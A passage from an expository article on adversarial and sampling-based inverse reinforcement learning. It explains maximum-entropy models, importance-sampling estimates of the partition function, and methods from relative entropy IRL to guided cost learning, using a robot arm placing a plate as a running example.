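# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: sampling distributions and learned reward functions

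## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and the sum that makes it hard

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from recorded behaviour, the reward function that a demonstrator appears to pursue. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores each step, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour with a high total score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. Even a robot that inserts a peg into a hole using camera images needs a far from trivial one, as Gleave and Toyer note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000. The largest published application to date is in Google Maps, according to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference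 function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Adversarial methods learn from demonstrations by training a classifier and a policy against each other. The classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, while the policy learns to produce behaviour that the classifier cannot tell from the demonstrator's. In the methods that also recover a reward, this training serves to estimate a sum over all possible behaviours.

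### A robot arm and a plate

Suppose a robot arm must put a plate into a drying rack. The *state* holds everything that affects what happens next: the angles and speeds of the joints, the plate's position and tilt, and the rack's position. An *action* is one command to the motors. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, the same command may keep a wet plate in the gripper or let it slip. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory*, written τ, is one complete sequence of states and actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some papers use a *cost*, which is the negative of the reward.

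A person guides the arm by the wrist through the task twenty times, and these demonstrations are the data. An engineer could train a policy to copy the recorded commands, which might be enough in a kitchen where nothing ever moves. IRL aims to learn something more compact, a reward function that scores a plate upright in its slot highly and a plate on the floor badly, so that a new policy trained on it would do what the person did. Such a function is appealing because it might still apply after someone moves the rack.

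### Two ambiguities

Twenty demonstrations cover only a small fraction of the possible states, and policies that agree on those states fit the recordings equally well, whatever they do elsewhere. One response is to describe behaviour by a few *features*, such as path length or tilt, and to require only that the policy match the demonstrator's average total for each feature. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy that matches these averages earns as much reward as the demonstrator. But many policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same averages, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

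The other ambiguity would survive unlimited data. Even for a policy known in every detail, many rewards make it optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does so trivially, because under it every policy is optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also leaves the best policy where it was. A less obvious family of changes goes by the name of *potential shaping*. Choose any function φ of the state, the potential, and add its discounted change to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

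r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Let φ be minus the plate's distance from the rack in centimetres, and set γ to 1. Moving the plate ten centimetres closer then earns ten extra points and moving it back loses them, so the arm gains nothing by swinging back and forth. In general, the intermediate terms cancel over a trajectory of T steps, so the discounted additions sum to γᵀφ(final state) − φ(first state). The policy can't affect the first state, and with discounting the final term vanishes over a long horizon. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any other form of addition may change the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

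Differences of scale and shaping don't change which policy is optimal in the current environment, so Gleave and Toyer set them aside. They worry more about rewards that agree on the demonstrated states but differ in states that no demonstration reached. For example, if all twenty demonstrations use dry plates, the learned reward for a slipping plate is almost arbitrary.

### From rewards to probabilities

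Ziebart and his co-authors dealt with the first ambiguity by a principle from statistics. Among all distributions over trajectories that reproduce the demonstrator's average features, they chose the one with the highest *entropy*, that is, the most evenly spread one, which adds no preference that the data do not require. For deterministic dynamics the result is the *maximum-entropy model*. With θ for the adjustable parameters and c(τ, θ) for the total cost of a trajectory, it reads:

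p(τ | θ) = exp(−c(τ, θ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) = Σ exp(−c(τ, θ)), summed over all feasible trajectories

Z is the *partition function*, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For continuous trajectories, the sum becomes an integral. Two trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each additional unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.72. If the arm had only three possible trajectories, with costs 1, 2 and 5, the exponentials of their negative costs would be 0.368, 0.135 and 0.007. Z would be their sum, 0.510, and the probabilities would be about 72%, 27% and 1%. The model therefore gives a clumsy demonstration a low probability rather than ruling it out, which matters for human data because people rarely act optimally under any simple reward.

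Dividing by Z normalises each trajectory's probability over all possible trajectories. Earlier probabilistic models normalised separately in each state, over the actions available there. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road and fork later. The older model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. However, computing Z requires a sum over every trajectory the agent could have taken.

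### The gradient as a difference of two averages

To fit θ, one makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. The log-probability of a single demonstration is

log p(τ | θ) = −c(τ, θ) − log Z(θ)

The derivative of the first term is easy to compute. For the second, the chain rule gives

∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ)) Σ ∇ exp(−c(τ, θ)) = −Σ p(τ | θ) ∇c(τ, θ)

The factor exp(−c)/Z has reappeared inside the sum, and it is the model's own probability for the trajectory. The sum is therefore an average over trajectories drawn from the model. Writing L for the average log-probability of the demonstrations, one obtains

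∇L(θ) = (average of ∇c over the model's trajectories) − (average of ∇c over the demonstrations)

Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of path length and tilt. The demonstrations average 60 centimetres and 2 degrees, while trajectories from the current model average 50 centimetres and 30 degrees. Subtracting the demonstration averages from the model's gives −10 and +28, so the next step lowers the weight on path length and raises the weight on tilt. Longer trajectories that keep the plate level become more probable. Learning stops when the two sets of averages agree, which is the feature-matching condition again, except that it now determines a single distribution.

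When the cost is linear in its features and the dynamics are deterministic, L has no misleading local peaks, so simple gradient steps find the best θ. If a neural network replaces the weighted sum, neither this property nor the original entropy argument holds, although Gleave and Toyer observe that the method still appears to work well in practice. The gradient has the same form in both cases.

### Why the second average is hard

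We can compute the average over demonstrations from the recordings alone, but the average over the model's trajectories requires a distribution that depends on Z, changes with every adjustment of θ, and has no recorded samples. Listing all the trajectories is infeasible because five possible actions at each of a hundred steps already make about 10⁷⁰ sequences.

Early methods avoided the list by using *dynamic programming*, which works here because trajectories through the same state share their continuations. In the 2008 algorithm, a backward pass starts from the end of the task and computes a partial partition function for every state, which is the sum of exponentiated rewards over all continuations from that state. Each action's share of this sum is its probability. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to calculate how often the model visits each state, beginning from the starting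 state. Those visit frequencies, multiplied by the features, give the second average.

Both passes use the dynamics explicitly and go through every state. How many states are too many depends on the problem. Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the road network around Pittsburgh, which had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment. But the network was deterministic, its map was known, and it had only about 900,000 transitions. They still restricted the sum to a smaller class of reasonably good paths to speed up the computation. The data came from 25 taxi drivers, and the test set held 7,403 trips. The most likely path under the fitted model covered on average 78.79% of the distance actually driven, against 77.30% for the action-by-action model and 72.38% for a rule that picks the fastest route. The model matched at least nine tenths of the route on 52.98% of trips, so Rawat and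 Rust overstate the result when they report that it predicted nearly 80% of paths correctly. The model's lead over the alternatives was statistically significant but small.

The arm is much harder to handle than the map. Its seven joints each have an angle and a speed, so a grid with ten values per variable has 10¹⁴ states before counting the plate's own variables. Without special structure, the number of operations in one sweep of dynamic programming is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and IRL repeats such sweeps for every trial value of θ. An engineer also usually cannot write down the physics of a wet plate against a rubber gripper as a table of probabilities.

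A careless approximation can make the learned reward worse. In the experiments of *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an exact algorithm for the original model learned better rewards than the approximate ones.

### Estimating the average from samples

The alternative is to run the arm, or a simulation of it, and estimate the average from the resulting trajectories. This needs no table of dynamics, because the world or simulator supplies the next state. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides the field the same way, into dynamic programming for small discrete problems and sampling for continuous ones.

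Sampling from the model directly would require its optimal policy, which is what dynamic programming was meant to find. *Importance sampling* gets round this. One draws trajectories from some other distribution q, the *sampling distribution* or sampler, and corrects for the difference by weighting each trajectory:

w(τ) = exp(−c(τ, θ)) / q(τ)

A trajectory that q produces more often than the model would receives a small weight, and one that q neglects receives a large weight. For any quantity f, such as ∇c,

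average of f under the model = (average of w·f under q) / (average of w under q)

The denominator is an estimate of Z, so the method requires the value of q(τ) but not Z in advance. If the dynamics are deterministic and q comes from a known policy with a fixed starting state, q(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities along the trajectory.

The formula is correct for every q that gives some probability to every trajectory the model allows, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on q. For the earlier three trajectories with costs 1, 2 and 5, a sampler that draws each a third of the time gives weights of 1.10, 0.41 and 0.02, whose mean is 0.51, the true Z. Suppose the sampler instead draws the lowest-cost trajectory 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A batch of a hundred samples then misses the lowest-cost trajectory with probability 37%, and the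 estimate of Z comes out near 0.14. When a batch does include that trajectory, its weight of about 37 dominates the estimate. With millions of possible trajectories, most of them high-cost and a few low-cost, a poor sampler fails this way in nearly every batch.

The best choice of q is p itself, because every weight then equals Z and no correction is needed. But p is unknown, and it changes whenever the cost does. A useful sampler therefore has to resemble good behaviour under a cost that is still being learned.

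### Where the trajectory model misleads

So far the dynamics have been deterministic. For random dynamics, the 2008 paper multiplied each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of its transitions. This is an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Where the assumption fails, the model assigns too much probability to risky actions.

Gleave and Toyer show this with an example simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path of two steps. It can also try a one-step shortcut, which reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5, so no sensible agent takes it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.1 and each reward is counted once, on arrival. The safe trajectory then scores exp(0.1), or 1.11, while the lucky shortcut scores ½·exp(1), or 1.36,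 and the unlucky one almost zero. After normalisation, the lucky shortcut has a probability of 55%, though no policy can make it happen more than half the time, and the unlucky one, which should be just as likely, has a probability of almost zero. If the goal is worth 10 instead, the lucky shortcut's probability exceeds 99.9%. In effect, the formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, and subtracts only log 2 from its return. If such a model were fitted to a demonstrator who always takes the safe path, it would have to distort the reward to explain that behaviour.

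The fault lies in the entropy. The entropy of whole trajectories has two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the randomness of the environment. Maximising the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes merely because they are uncertain. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, kept only the first part. Their *causal entropy* measures the randomness of each action given what the agent could know at the time, and so excludes states that chance had yet to settle. Maximising it under the same feature constraints leads to a recursion, here with discounting:

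Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of V(s′) over the next state s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of an action, V the value of a state, and π the policy. This is ordinary planning with a soft maximum over actions, so better actions are more probable but not certain. It differs from the 2008 algorithm in how it averages over random outcomes. The older recursion averages exponentials and then takes the logarithm, which lets a good outcome outweigh catastrophic ones, and it values the shortcut at 1 − log 2, about 0.31. The causal recursion averages the values themselves, so it values the shortcut at −49.5, and the probability of taking it falls below one in 10²¹.

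The same paper tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter with random, linearised dynamics, using five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of hovering. A controller optimised for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost. A rival method, which looks for a cost under which the demonstrations are strictly best, performed poorly. Theory guarantees the controller's result for quadratic costs like the helicopter's, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests the method on hard problems.

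Causal entropy corrects the model but does not reduce the computation needed to fit it. The gradient is still the difference between an average over the demonstrations and an average under the model, and the 2010 algorithms still compute the model average from known dynamics. When the dynamics are deterministic, the two models are the same, and log Z equals V at the starting state. Many sampling methods start from the simpler trajectory formula. One example is guided cost learning, which according to Gleave and Toyer is well founded only for deterministic dynamics.

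### Ways of obtaining the second average

Relative entropy IRL fixes the sampling distribution before reward learning begins and uses importance weights to correct for it. Guided cost learning trains the sampler together with the cost, running some reinforcement learning after each change to the cost. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against an unrestricted classifier and keeps the policy, not a reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in the narrow sense (AIRL) gives the classifier a form from which one can recover a reward. Other estimators, several of which Rawat and Rust survey, fit the reward to recorded transitions by maximum likelihood, without adversarial training.

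## Estimating the sum with a fixed sampling distribution

A fixed sampler lets an engineer collect all the data before learning the reward. For the plate-stacking arm, the engineer could run a simple controller, such as slow random movements around the rack, and record a thousand attempts together with the probability of each command. The rest can be done on a computer, because each trial value of θ changes the costs of the recorded trajectories, and hence their weights, but not the recordings themselves. The engineer doesn't have to train a policy against a partly learned cost or run that policy on the arm. The engineer can also choose a controller that is safe to run.

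If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the estimate of log Z on a fixed set of samples is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is a convex function of the weights. The estimated log-likelihood is therefore concave, like the exact one, and has no misleading local peaks, regardless of the samples' quality.

### Relative entropy IRL

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy. Let Q be the distribution over trajectories that this policy produces in the environment. Among all distributions P whose average features come within a tolerance εᵢ of the demonstrator's, they choose the one closest to Q. They measure closeness by *relative entropy*, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

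KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/Q(τ))

This is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as P favours trajectories that are rare under Q. The solution has a familiar form:

P(τ | θ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) = Σ Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ))

Here f(τ) holds the trajectory's feature totals, so θ·f(τ) is its total reward. A reward of zero reproduces the baseline, and the learned reward accounts for how the demonstrator departs from it. If the baseline picks actions uniformly at random and all trajectories have the same length, this is the 2008 formula of Ziebart and colleagues, which is too optimistic about risky actions when the dynamics are random.

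The tolerances come from Hoeffding's bound, a standard limit on how far a sample average can differ from the true average. In the fitting problem, they become a penalty of εᵢ|θᵢ| on each weight, so a feature's weight stays at zero unless the demonstrations differ from the baseline by more than its tolerance.

To follow the gradient, one needs the average features under P. Write U(τ) for the product of the baseline's action probabilities along a trajectory, π(τ) for the same product under the policy that made the recordings, and M(τ) for the product of the environment's own transition probabilities. Before normalisation, the model gives a trajectory the probability M·U·exp(θ·f), while the recordings contain it with probability M·π. The importance weight is the ratio of the two:

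w(τ) = M(τ)U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / (M(τ)π(τ)) = (U(τ)/π(τ)) exp(θ·f(τ))

M cancels because the same environment produced both. If a wet plate slips in three grasps out of ten, then about three in ten of the recorded grasps already slip, and nobody needs to know the figure. The engineer needs only the action probabilities, and when the recording policy is itself the baseline, even those cancel. With f̂ᵢ for the demonstrator's average of feature i, the estimated gradient is

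f̂ᵢ − Σ w(τ)fᵢ(τ) / Σ w(τ) − αᵢεᵢ

where the sums run over the recordings and αᵢ is 1 or −1, matching the sign of θᵢ, so that the last term pulls the weight towards zero.

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on three problems. The first was a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, where an attempt to change speed succeeds with probability 0.9 when the car is slow and 0.2 when it is fast. The reward had three features, and an expert supplied ten demonstrations. The researchers scored each method by computing the optimal policy for its learned reward under the true dynamics. Relative entropy IRL, with trajectories from a uniformly random policy, came close to the expert's performance. So did the maximum-entropy method with a dynamics model estimated from the same kind of samples, but it was also given a list of the possible next states. A third method ran a full reinforcement learning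 procedure at each step and did worse because it needed far more samples. Copying the expert's action in the nearest demonstrated state required about 100 demonstrations to perform as well.

The second problem was a 50-by-50 grid where moves succeeded 70% of the time and starting positions were spread over the whole grid. The estimated dynamics were inaccurate, and the maximum-entropy method failed to learn the high reward of the goal, so its average return was zero. Relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the expert's from ten random trajectories. Ten trajectories of 100 steps can visit at most 1,000 of the 2,500 cells, so an accurate estimate of Z is unlikely to explain this success. The method needed only a rough comparison between the expert's behavior and random movement.

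The third problem was ball-in-a-cup, a game in which a player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The researchers recorded 17 human movements and used ten of them as demonstrations. They then ran a local search, starting from perturbed versions of the other seven, to find movements with a high learned reward. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the search reached an average success rate of 100% over three runs. This result is weaker than it sounds because the test took place in simulation, the search began near human movements, and one of the reward's features recorded whether the ball was in the cup, which was also the measure of success.

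### When the samples miss the good trajectories

Suppose that the arm had only 1,000 possible trajectories. Ten of them place the plate in the rack and cost 0, while the other 990 drop it and cost 10. Then

Z = 10·exp(0) + 990·exp(−10) ≈ 10.045

A uniform sampler draws each trajectory with probability 1/1,000, so a good trajectory has a weight of 1,000 and a bad one a weight of 0.045. The mean weight in a batch estimates Z. For batches of fifty draws the possibilities are these:

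| Good trajectories in the batch | Probability | Estimate of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.045 |
| 1 | 31% | 20 |
| 2 | 8% | 40 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 60 or more |

The estimates average 10.045 over many batches, as expected from the theory, but no single batch of fifty gives an estimate near that value. The most common estimate is about 220 times too small.

The same errors enter the gradient. Suppose the good trajectories tilt the plate by 2 degrees on average, as the demonstrations do, and the bad ones by 30. Under the current cost, the good trajectories hold 99.55% of the probability, so the model's true average tilt is 2.13 degrees. The correct gradient for the tilt weight is therefore 0.13, and the cost needs hardly any change. A batch without a good trajectory puts the model's average at 30 degrees and the gradient at 28, which is again more than 220 times too large. The next step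 then raises the tilt weight sharply, as if the model still gave a high probability to dropping the plate. A batch with one good trajectory gives it 99.8% of the total weight, so the gradient compares the demonstrations with a single motion and is affected by all of that motion's accidental features.

With one fixed set of recordings, the same omission distorts every step, whereas fresh batches would at least make different errors. A weighted average of recorded tilts can never fall below the smallest of them. If every recording tilts the plate by at least 20 degrees, the estimated gradient is at least 18 whatever the weights, and the learned coefficient on tilt rises without limit. Only a penalty or tolerance larger than that gap would stop it. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) reports that this happens frequently with small batches, and that the demonstrations had to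 be added to the samples to prevent it.

Taking more draws from the same distribution reduces the error slowly. In the example, the relative standard error of the estimate is about √(99/n) for n draws, or 141% for fifty draws and 31% for a thousand. Reducing it to 10% takes 9,900 draws, nearly ten times the number of possible trajectories, so listing every trajectory would take less computation.

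Chatterjee and Diaconis proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) that accurate estimation requires roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) samples, where p is the target distribution and q is the sampler. For the thousand trajectories, this threshold is about 95 samples. A reliable estimate needs more, since 95 draws still miss every good trajectory 38% of the time. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives bounds for sample sizes above and below the threshold. If the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average, far fewer samples will almost certainly underestimate the sum, and the error shrinks once the number of samples is well above the threshold.

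By this rule, long tasks are hard for a fixed sampler because the relative entropy between two policies adds up over the steps of a trajectory. If the relative entropy between the model's policy and the sampler's is 0.1 per step, a task of 20 steps requires about exp(2), or 7, samples. A task of 100 steps requires about 22,000, and one of 200 steps nearly 500 million.

### Sampling near the demonstrations

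Since the demonstrations already show where low-cost trajectories lie, one can put the samples there. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, did this for continuous motion. They assume that a control's cost is inversely proportional to the variance of its noise. Under that assumption, path integral control theory gives the distribution of optimal trajectories in closed form, and they approximate it on a finite set that includes the demonstrations:

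P(τ) = exp(−S(τ)/λ) / Σ exp(−S(τₖ)/λ)

S is the total cost of a path, λ is a constant that sets how much differences in cost matter, and the sum runs over the set. In their one test, a simulated point mass moved across a plane from (0, 0) to (1, 1). They used a single optimal trajectory as the demonstration, generated 50 samples around it by perturbing its parameters, and fitted the weights of six features. After each fit, they computed the best trajectory under the current cost and added it to the set, so the set was not strictly fixed and each round required solving a control problem. The recovered cost improved over the rounds, but they describe the results as preliminary and did not compare the method with any other.

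Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) applied path integral IRL to robot arms in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*. They require only that each demonstration be better than nearby trajectories. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights discards useless features while keeping the problem convex. They learned one cost function for choosing among joint positions that put the hand in the same place, and another for planning whole motions to grasp and manipulate objects. They report better results than earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings.

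Both versions count the samples equally, without importance weights. Finn and colleagues argue that this makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent, meaning it can converge to a wrong value even with unlimited samples. Sampling only near the demonstration causes a separate problem. Small changes to a careful motion may tip the plate or scrape the rack, so the fitted cost function assigns a higher cost to both. But no sample near the demonstration throws the plate across the kitchen, so the fit would not penalize a cost function that assigned throwing a very low cost.

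Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson, in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, met this problem when they used Kalakrishnan's method to learn how sensitive soft objects are, with surgery in mind. A user pushed a probe between the objects, and the method inferred from the path which ones the user tried to spare. If neither the demonstrations nor the samples around them touched an object, the data gave no meaningful sensitivity value for it. Even when every object was touched, sensitivities could not be compared across groups if the demonstrations fell into separate groups. The researchers kept the sampler and added an algorithm that picks the next task for the user to demonstrate until the comparisons form a ranking.

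### Classifying single transitions

Long trajectories cause much of the trouble, and one can avoid them by comparing single steps. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, starts from a simplified control problem in which the agent directly chooses the probabilities π(s′ | s) of the next state. It pays for the relative entropy between its choice and a baseline b(s′ | s). For the optimal choice, with β as a scale factor, r as the reward of a state and V as its value,

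log [π(s′ | s) / b(s′ | s)] = β(r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s))

Each state now has its own normalising sum, contained in V(s), which a neural network learns along with the reward.

The left side is the logarithm of a ratio, which a classifier can estimate without knowing either probability. Take equal numbers of expert and baseline transitions, and let D be the probability that a transition came from the expert. If a transition is three times as common in the expert data, the best possible classifier gives D = 0.75, and log(D/(1 − D)) recovers the logarithm of three. Uchibe builds the classifier so that

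log [D / (1 − D)] = h(s) + r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

with β absorbed into r and V. The extra term h(s) corrects for states that occur more often in one dataset than in the other, and a preliminary classifier on states alone supplies it. After that, ordinary logistic regression fits r and V from two fixed datasets, with no reinforcement learning until the reward is finished.

Uchibe compared computing times on the board game Reversi. The expert data were the winners' moves in games among three programs, and the baseline data came from two random players. Each set held 100,000 transitions. Uchibe's method took 4.5 hours to estimate a reward, against 38.5 hours for a maximum-entropy method that repeatedly solved for the optimal policy with dynamic programming. Policies trained on the two rewards played about equally well. Path integral IRL took 1.7 hours, but its reward was slightly worse.

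On six Atari video games, with 1.5 million frames of human play as expert data, path integral IRL performed extremely poorly. Uchibe suspects that the length and variability of the trajectories were the cause, which is consistent with the exponential growth in required samples. For his own method, random play ended the games too early to serve as a baseline, so he returned to each state in the human data, took one random action and recorded the result. This gave his method an advantage that would seldom be available on a robot. Policies trained on the learned reward still scored lower than those trained on the game's score, though when they started from a learned value function they slightly outperformed the human players on two games.

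Uchibe says the method's major limitation is the baseline dataset, because the estimated reward depends heavily on it. If the baseline transitions are very different from the expert's, a classifier separates them by any obvious difference and learns little about what the expert was trying to do. Uchibe and Doya (2020) later combined the reward estimate with policy training in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*. Other methods do without the sampler by first fitting a policy to the demonstrations.

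### Where a fixed sampler is enough

A fixed sampling distribution works when the task is short, the samples cover every kind of behaviour that the model might favour, and the reward has few features, so *Model-Based Imitation Learning Using Entropy Regularization of Model and Policy* (2022) is too sweeping in calling it unhelpful in practice. The number of features matters because some weighted mixture of the samples must reproduce all the demonstrator's averages at once. With one feature, one sample above the demonstrator's average and one below it are enough. With the 290 features that Boularias and colleagues used in ball-in-a-cup, an exact match generally takes at least 291 samples, although their tolerances relax this requirement.

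Driving comes close to meeting these conditions, since the road and the physics of the car limit the range of sensible manoeuvres. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that a driver chooses among a limited number of generated, feasible trajectories. Z is then a short sum that can be computed exactly, but the generated trajectories may not include what real drivers would do. The *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) takes its samples from the car's motion planner, which already generates a large set of possible actions, and trains a neural network to adapt the reward to the traffic situation.

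The best evidence for a carefully designed sampler comes from *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020). Its sampler uses knowledge of vehicle motion and path planning. On recorded traffic, the method matched human trajectories more closely than three other popular IRL algorithms, gave unseen demonstrations a higher likelihood and converged significantly faster. However, the design is specific to ground vehicles, and the paper leaves systems with more dimensions, such as robot arms, to future work. A sampler for a robot arm could not use lanes to narrow down the possible motions.

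## Learning the sampling distribution together with the cost

A robot arm has no lanes to guide the sampling, but the partly learned cost can guide it. Even a rough cost function assigns a lower cost to a plate near the rack than to one on the floor, so a controller trained on it produces useful trajectories more often than random movement does. Guided cost learning (GCL), which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, therefore trains the sampler and the cost together.

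Most earlier IRL algorithms solved a full control problem for every trial value of the cost parameters. GCL instead runs a single policy search and changes the cost slightly in each round, so the samples collected to improve the controller are also used to fit the cost. On a real robot, this reduced the number of trajectories per task to roughly a hundred.

### One round of the algorithm

Training starts from a controller that either moves randomly or roughly follows the average demonstration. Each round has four steps:

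1. Run the current controller and record a few trajectories (five per round in the simulated experiments).
2. Add them to a pool that holds the trajectories from all earlier rounds.
3. Update the cost, using batches of demonstrations and pooled trajectories with importance weights.
4. Improve the controller against the new cost, with a bonus for randomness, and return to step 1.

A neural network turns the robot's state directly into 20 or 100 learned features, without hand-designed ones. The cost is the squared length of a linear function of these features plus a fixed penalty on motor torque. The simulated tasks needed between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. Finn and colleagues set the initial parameters so that the hidden layers pass the state through unchanged and learning begins from an ordinary quadratic cost. They found that this initialisation generalised better. The gradient is still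 the difference between an average over the demonstrations and a weighted average over the samples.

For step 4, they adapted a method that Levine and Abbeel published in 2014. At each time step, the controller computes a torque as a linear function of the state and adds Gaussian noise. The algorithm isn't given a model of the physics, so it fits a separate linear approximation of the dynamics to the recorded transitions at each time step. It then solves the resulting control problem with a standard technique for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The approximation holds only near the recorded motions, so a constraint limits the relative entropy between the new trajectory distribution and the previous one. This limit also keeps the controller from adapting too far to an early, inaccurate cost.

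The controller doesn't have to be optimal before the next cost update. As Gleave and Toyer explain, a few steps of reinforcement learning can be enough, because the importance weights correct for the remaining difference between the sampler and the model.

### The best sampler is the model of the expert

Step 4 aims at a particular distribution. Let p be the maximum-entropy model under the current cost, p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z. The relative entropy from the sampler q to this model is

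KL(q‖p) = (average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) under q) = (average cost under q) − (entropy of q) + log Z

Since log Z does not depend on q, a sampler that minimises its average cost minus its entropy also minimises this divergence. The minimum is zero, at q = p, where a single draw gives the exact value of Z. *Optimality in importance sampling* (Llorente and Martino, 2025) surveys such results and explains that, in general, the proposal with the least variance for estimating a normalising constant is proportional to the function being summed. Here that function is exp(−c), so the best proposal is p, and the maximum-entropy model assumes that the expert's trajectories also follow p. If training succeeds, the sampler therefore behaves like the expert.

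The table compares five samplers on the earlier example of the arm with 1,000 possible trajectories. Ten of these place the plate and have cost 0, and the other 990 drop it and have cost 10, so Z is 10.045.

| Sampler | Average cost | Entropy | Cost minus entropy | Estimate of Z from fifty draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all 1,000 | 9.90 | 6.91 | 2.99 | Standard error 141% |
| Half its mass on the ten good ones | 5.00 | 5.29 | −0.29 | Standard error 14% |
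| One good trajectory only | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always 1 |
| Five of the ten good ones | 0 | 1.61 | −1.61 | Always 5 |
| Ideal, proportional to exp(−c) | 0.04 | 2.35 | −2.31 | Always 10.045 |

The second sampler helps even though it still drops the plate half the time. Each good trajectory now has a probability of 5% and a weight of 20, compared with a weight of 1,000 under uniform sampling. The probability that a batch of fifty contains no good trajectories is below one in 10¹⁵. The number of draws needed for a relative error ε is about χ²/ε², where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (Block and Shetty, 2026) recovers this standard rule as a special case of a more general theory. For the second sampler, χ² is about 1, so an error of 10% takes about 100 draws, compared with 9,900 under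 uniform sampling.

A controller that always repeats one good trajectory has the lowest possible cost but is a bad sampler. Every weight equals 1, so the estimate of Z is a tenth of the true value, and because the weights never vary, nothing in the batch reveals the error. The entropy bonus is meant to prevent this collapse, but it does so imperfectly. The sampler with five of the ten good trajectories does much better on the training objective than the half-and-half one, yet its estimate of Z is off by a factor of two however many draws one takes. This happens because minimising KL(q‖p) strongly discourages trajectories that are unlikely under the model but only mildly discourages leaving out likely ones. The accuracy of importance sampling depends on the opposite divergence, KL(p‖q), which is infinite for this sampler. A Gaussian controller never gives a trajectory a probability of exactly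 zero, but if it has learned to approach the rack from the left, it may almost never approach from the right.

The gradient in the cost update uses the model's average of ∇c, so a perfect estimate of Z is also not quite what the update needs. The algorithm computes this average as a ratio of two weighted sums. Owen (2025) points out in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* that even the best sampler leaves some variance in ratios of this kind. He shows that one can approach zero variance only by changing the estimator, for example by estimating the numerator and the denominator separately.

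In the plate example, suppose every good trajectory tilts the plate by 2 degrees and every bad one by 30, so that the correct gradient for the tilt weight is 0.13, as before. Under the sampler that is ideal for Z, 80% of batches of fifty contain no dropped plate and give a gradient of zero. Most of the others contain exactly one and give 0.56. The standard error is 0.26, twice the correct gradient. The half-and-half sampler has a standard error of only 0.035, about seven times smaller, because it records many dropped plates and gives each a small weight. Some failures in the data are therefore useful, and GCL gets them from its pool of old trajectories.

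### Old trajectories and added demonstrations

The pool mixes trajectories from many controllers, which raises the question of what probability to divide by. Finn and colleagues divide by the average over all k controllers used so far:

w(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / [(1/k)(q₁(τ) + … + qₖ(τ))]

Dividing each trajectory by its probability under its own controller would also be correct on average, but it would keep the largest weights from the early rounds. Suppose the arm sampled uniformly in round one and half-and-half in round two, with fifty draws each. A good trajectory from round one would have a weight of 1,000 under its own sampler. Under the mixture, its probability is (0.001 + 0.05)/2, or 0.0255, and its weight is 39. With the mixture, a large weight occurs only if every controller gave a low-cost trajectory a low probability.

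That still happens, especially early on, when the controllers may never have produced anything as good as a demonstration. The loss that the cost update minimises is

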